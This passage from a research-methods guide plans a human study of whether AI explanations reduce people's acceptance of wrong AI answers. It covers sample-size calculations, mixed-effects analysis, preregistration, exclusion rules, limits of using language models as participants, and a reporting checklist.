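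With a larger budget, the shop could give the policy to only half the participants in each group. If the real explanation helps only those who have the policy, it probably works by helping them check the answer.

### How many people

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers when they see only the answer, and the shop wants to be able to detect a fall to 40% with the real explanation. It uses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.4$, the number of judgements needed for each version is

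$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.49}{0.01}\approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple the number.

This formula treats every judgement as independent. But some people accept almost everything and others almost nothing, so four judgements by one person contain less information than one judgement each by four people. If $m$ is the number of wrong answers each person sees and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the shop has to multiply $n$ by

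$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. The shop then needs about 500 judgements for each version. That takes about 125 people per version, or about 500 people for all four. If the correlation is 0.3, the shop needs about 183 people per version, so it should estimate the correlation in a larger pilot or plan for a high value.

Doubling the number of wrong answers each person sees, from four to eight, reduces the number of people needed by only about a third, from 125 to about 82.

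Under the same assumptions, with 25 people per version, as in Palod and colleagues' study, the shop would have a reasonable chance of detecting a difference only if it were more than 20 points. The shop also plans two main comparisons: the real explanation with the answer alone, and the real explanation with the placebo. Making two comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, and if the shop uses a stricter threshold of 2.5% for each to allow for that, it needs about 150 people per version.

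Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. To claim that its explanations do not increase over-reliance, the shop has to decide in advance the largest increase it would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger one. Lukassen and colleagues set a range of negligible differences, but in one comparison only 34.8% of the probability fell inside it, so their results do not establish that the explanations were useless.

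### Analysing the results

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of each version while allowing for differences between people and between replies. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ accepts reply $j$, a simple model for the wrong answers is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{version}}+u_i+v_j$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of accepting the reply. $\beta_0$ is the baseline for the answer alone, and $\beta_{\text{version}}$ is the change from that baseline with another version. The term $u_i$ is higher for people who accept more replies, and $v_j$ is higher for replies that more people accept. "Mixed" means that the model combines the effects the shop wants to measure with these differences between people and between replies.

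For a typical person and reply, a fall in acceptance from 50% to 40% reduces the odds from 1 to about 0.67, so $\beta_{\text{version}}$ is $\log 0.67$, or about −0.4. The shop can add the right answers to the model and test whether the explanation affects them differently from the wrong ones. The shop should also let the effect of the explanation vary from reply to reply. If the effect varies a lot, the shop needs more replies, and recruiting more people will not make up for too few replies.

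Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should give the main measure, the comparisons, the number of participants, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. Without one, researchers can try several measures and report whichever turned out well, sometimes without realising it. A study with 20 unrelated measures will on average produce one "significant" result at the 5% threshold even if nothing has any effect.

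Exclusion rules can change who is in each group. In the chess study, the researchers removed attempts at test puzzles that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This reduced the number of people in the test results from 97 to 70, removing 31% of the group without explanations, 19% of the placebo group and 32% of the group with real explanations. The rule may have removed people whom the explanations had failed to help, as well as people who weren't trying. It is safer to exclude people using simple attention checks that don't depend on performance.

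### Language models as participants

Language models can judge thousands of replies quickly and cheaply, but recent studies give little reason to treat those judgments as estimates of what people would do. In Zhu and colleagues' study, how well models matched the students depended on whether the models could reason first. In Hong and Roth's study, the gains were much larger for models than for people, especially for the weaker model. Researchers could therefore change how useful an explanation appears by choosing a different model to read it.

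Lukassen and colleagues used only models and warn that their results are not direct evidence about people. They cite Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that models could reproduce people's conclusions about broad qualities of explanations but were weaker at checking numbers. The forecasting tasks depended heavily on numbers.

Their results also varied between experiments that should have matched. In two of them, the same models did the same task with the same kinds of information and the real explanations, but were right 39.2% of the time in one and 47.9% in the other. Differences in the prompts may explain this gap, but it is larger than any difference between versions within either experiment. The study's 2,730 judgements also all come from two models, which wrote the explanations too, so they are not equivalent to judgements from that many people.

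Before the main study, the shop could reasonably use models to find ambiguous questions or self-contradictory explanations, and to choose which of several designs to test on people. It could also use them to extend its results to more replies, but only if models and people showed similar differences between the four versions on a shared sample. It should not use them to estimate how many customers will open the policy, run out of patience or accept a wrong answer because they are in a hurry.

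### Reporting checklist

A report on such a study should give:

- the kind of tracing it tested and the main measure
- the full text of every version, and the evidence that the unfaithful explanations were unfaithful
- the name and date of the AI system
- the source of the wrong answers, how many each person saw and the system's error rate in normal use
- who took part, and how well similar people did without the system
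- the pay, the time limit, the tools allowed and how often people opened the evidence
- the numbers of people, replies and judgements, with the sample-size calculation
- how often people accepted right and wrong answers with each version, with margins of error
- the preregistered plan, any departures from it, and the results with and without excluded participants
- any judgements made by language models, separately from those made by people
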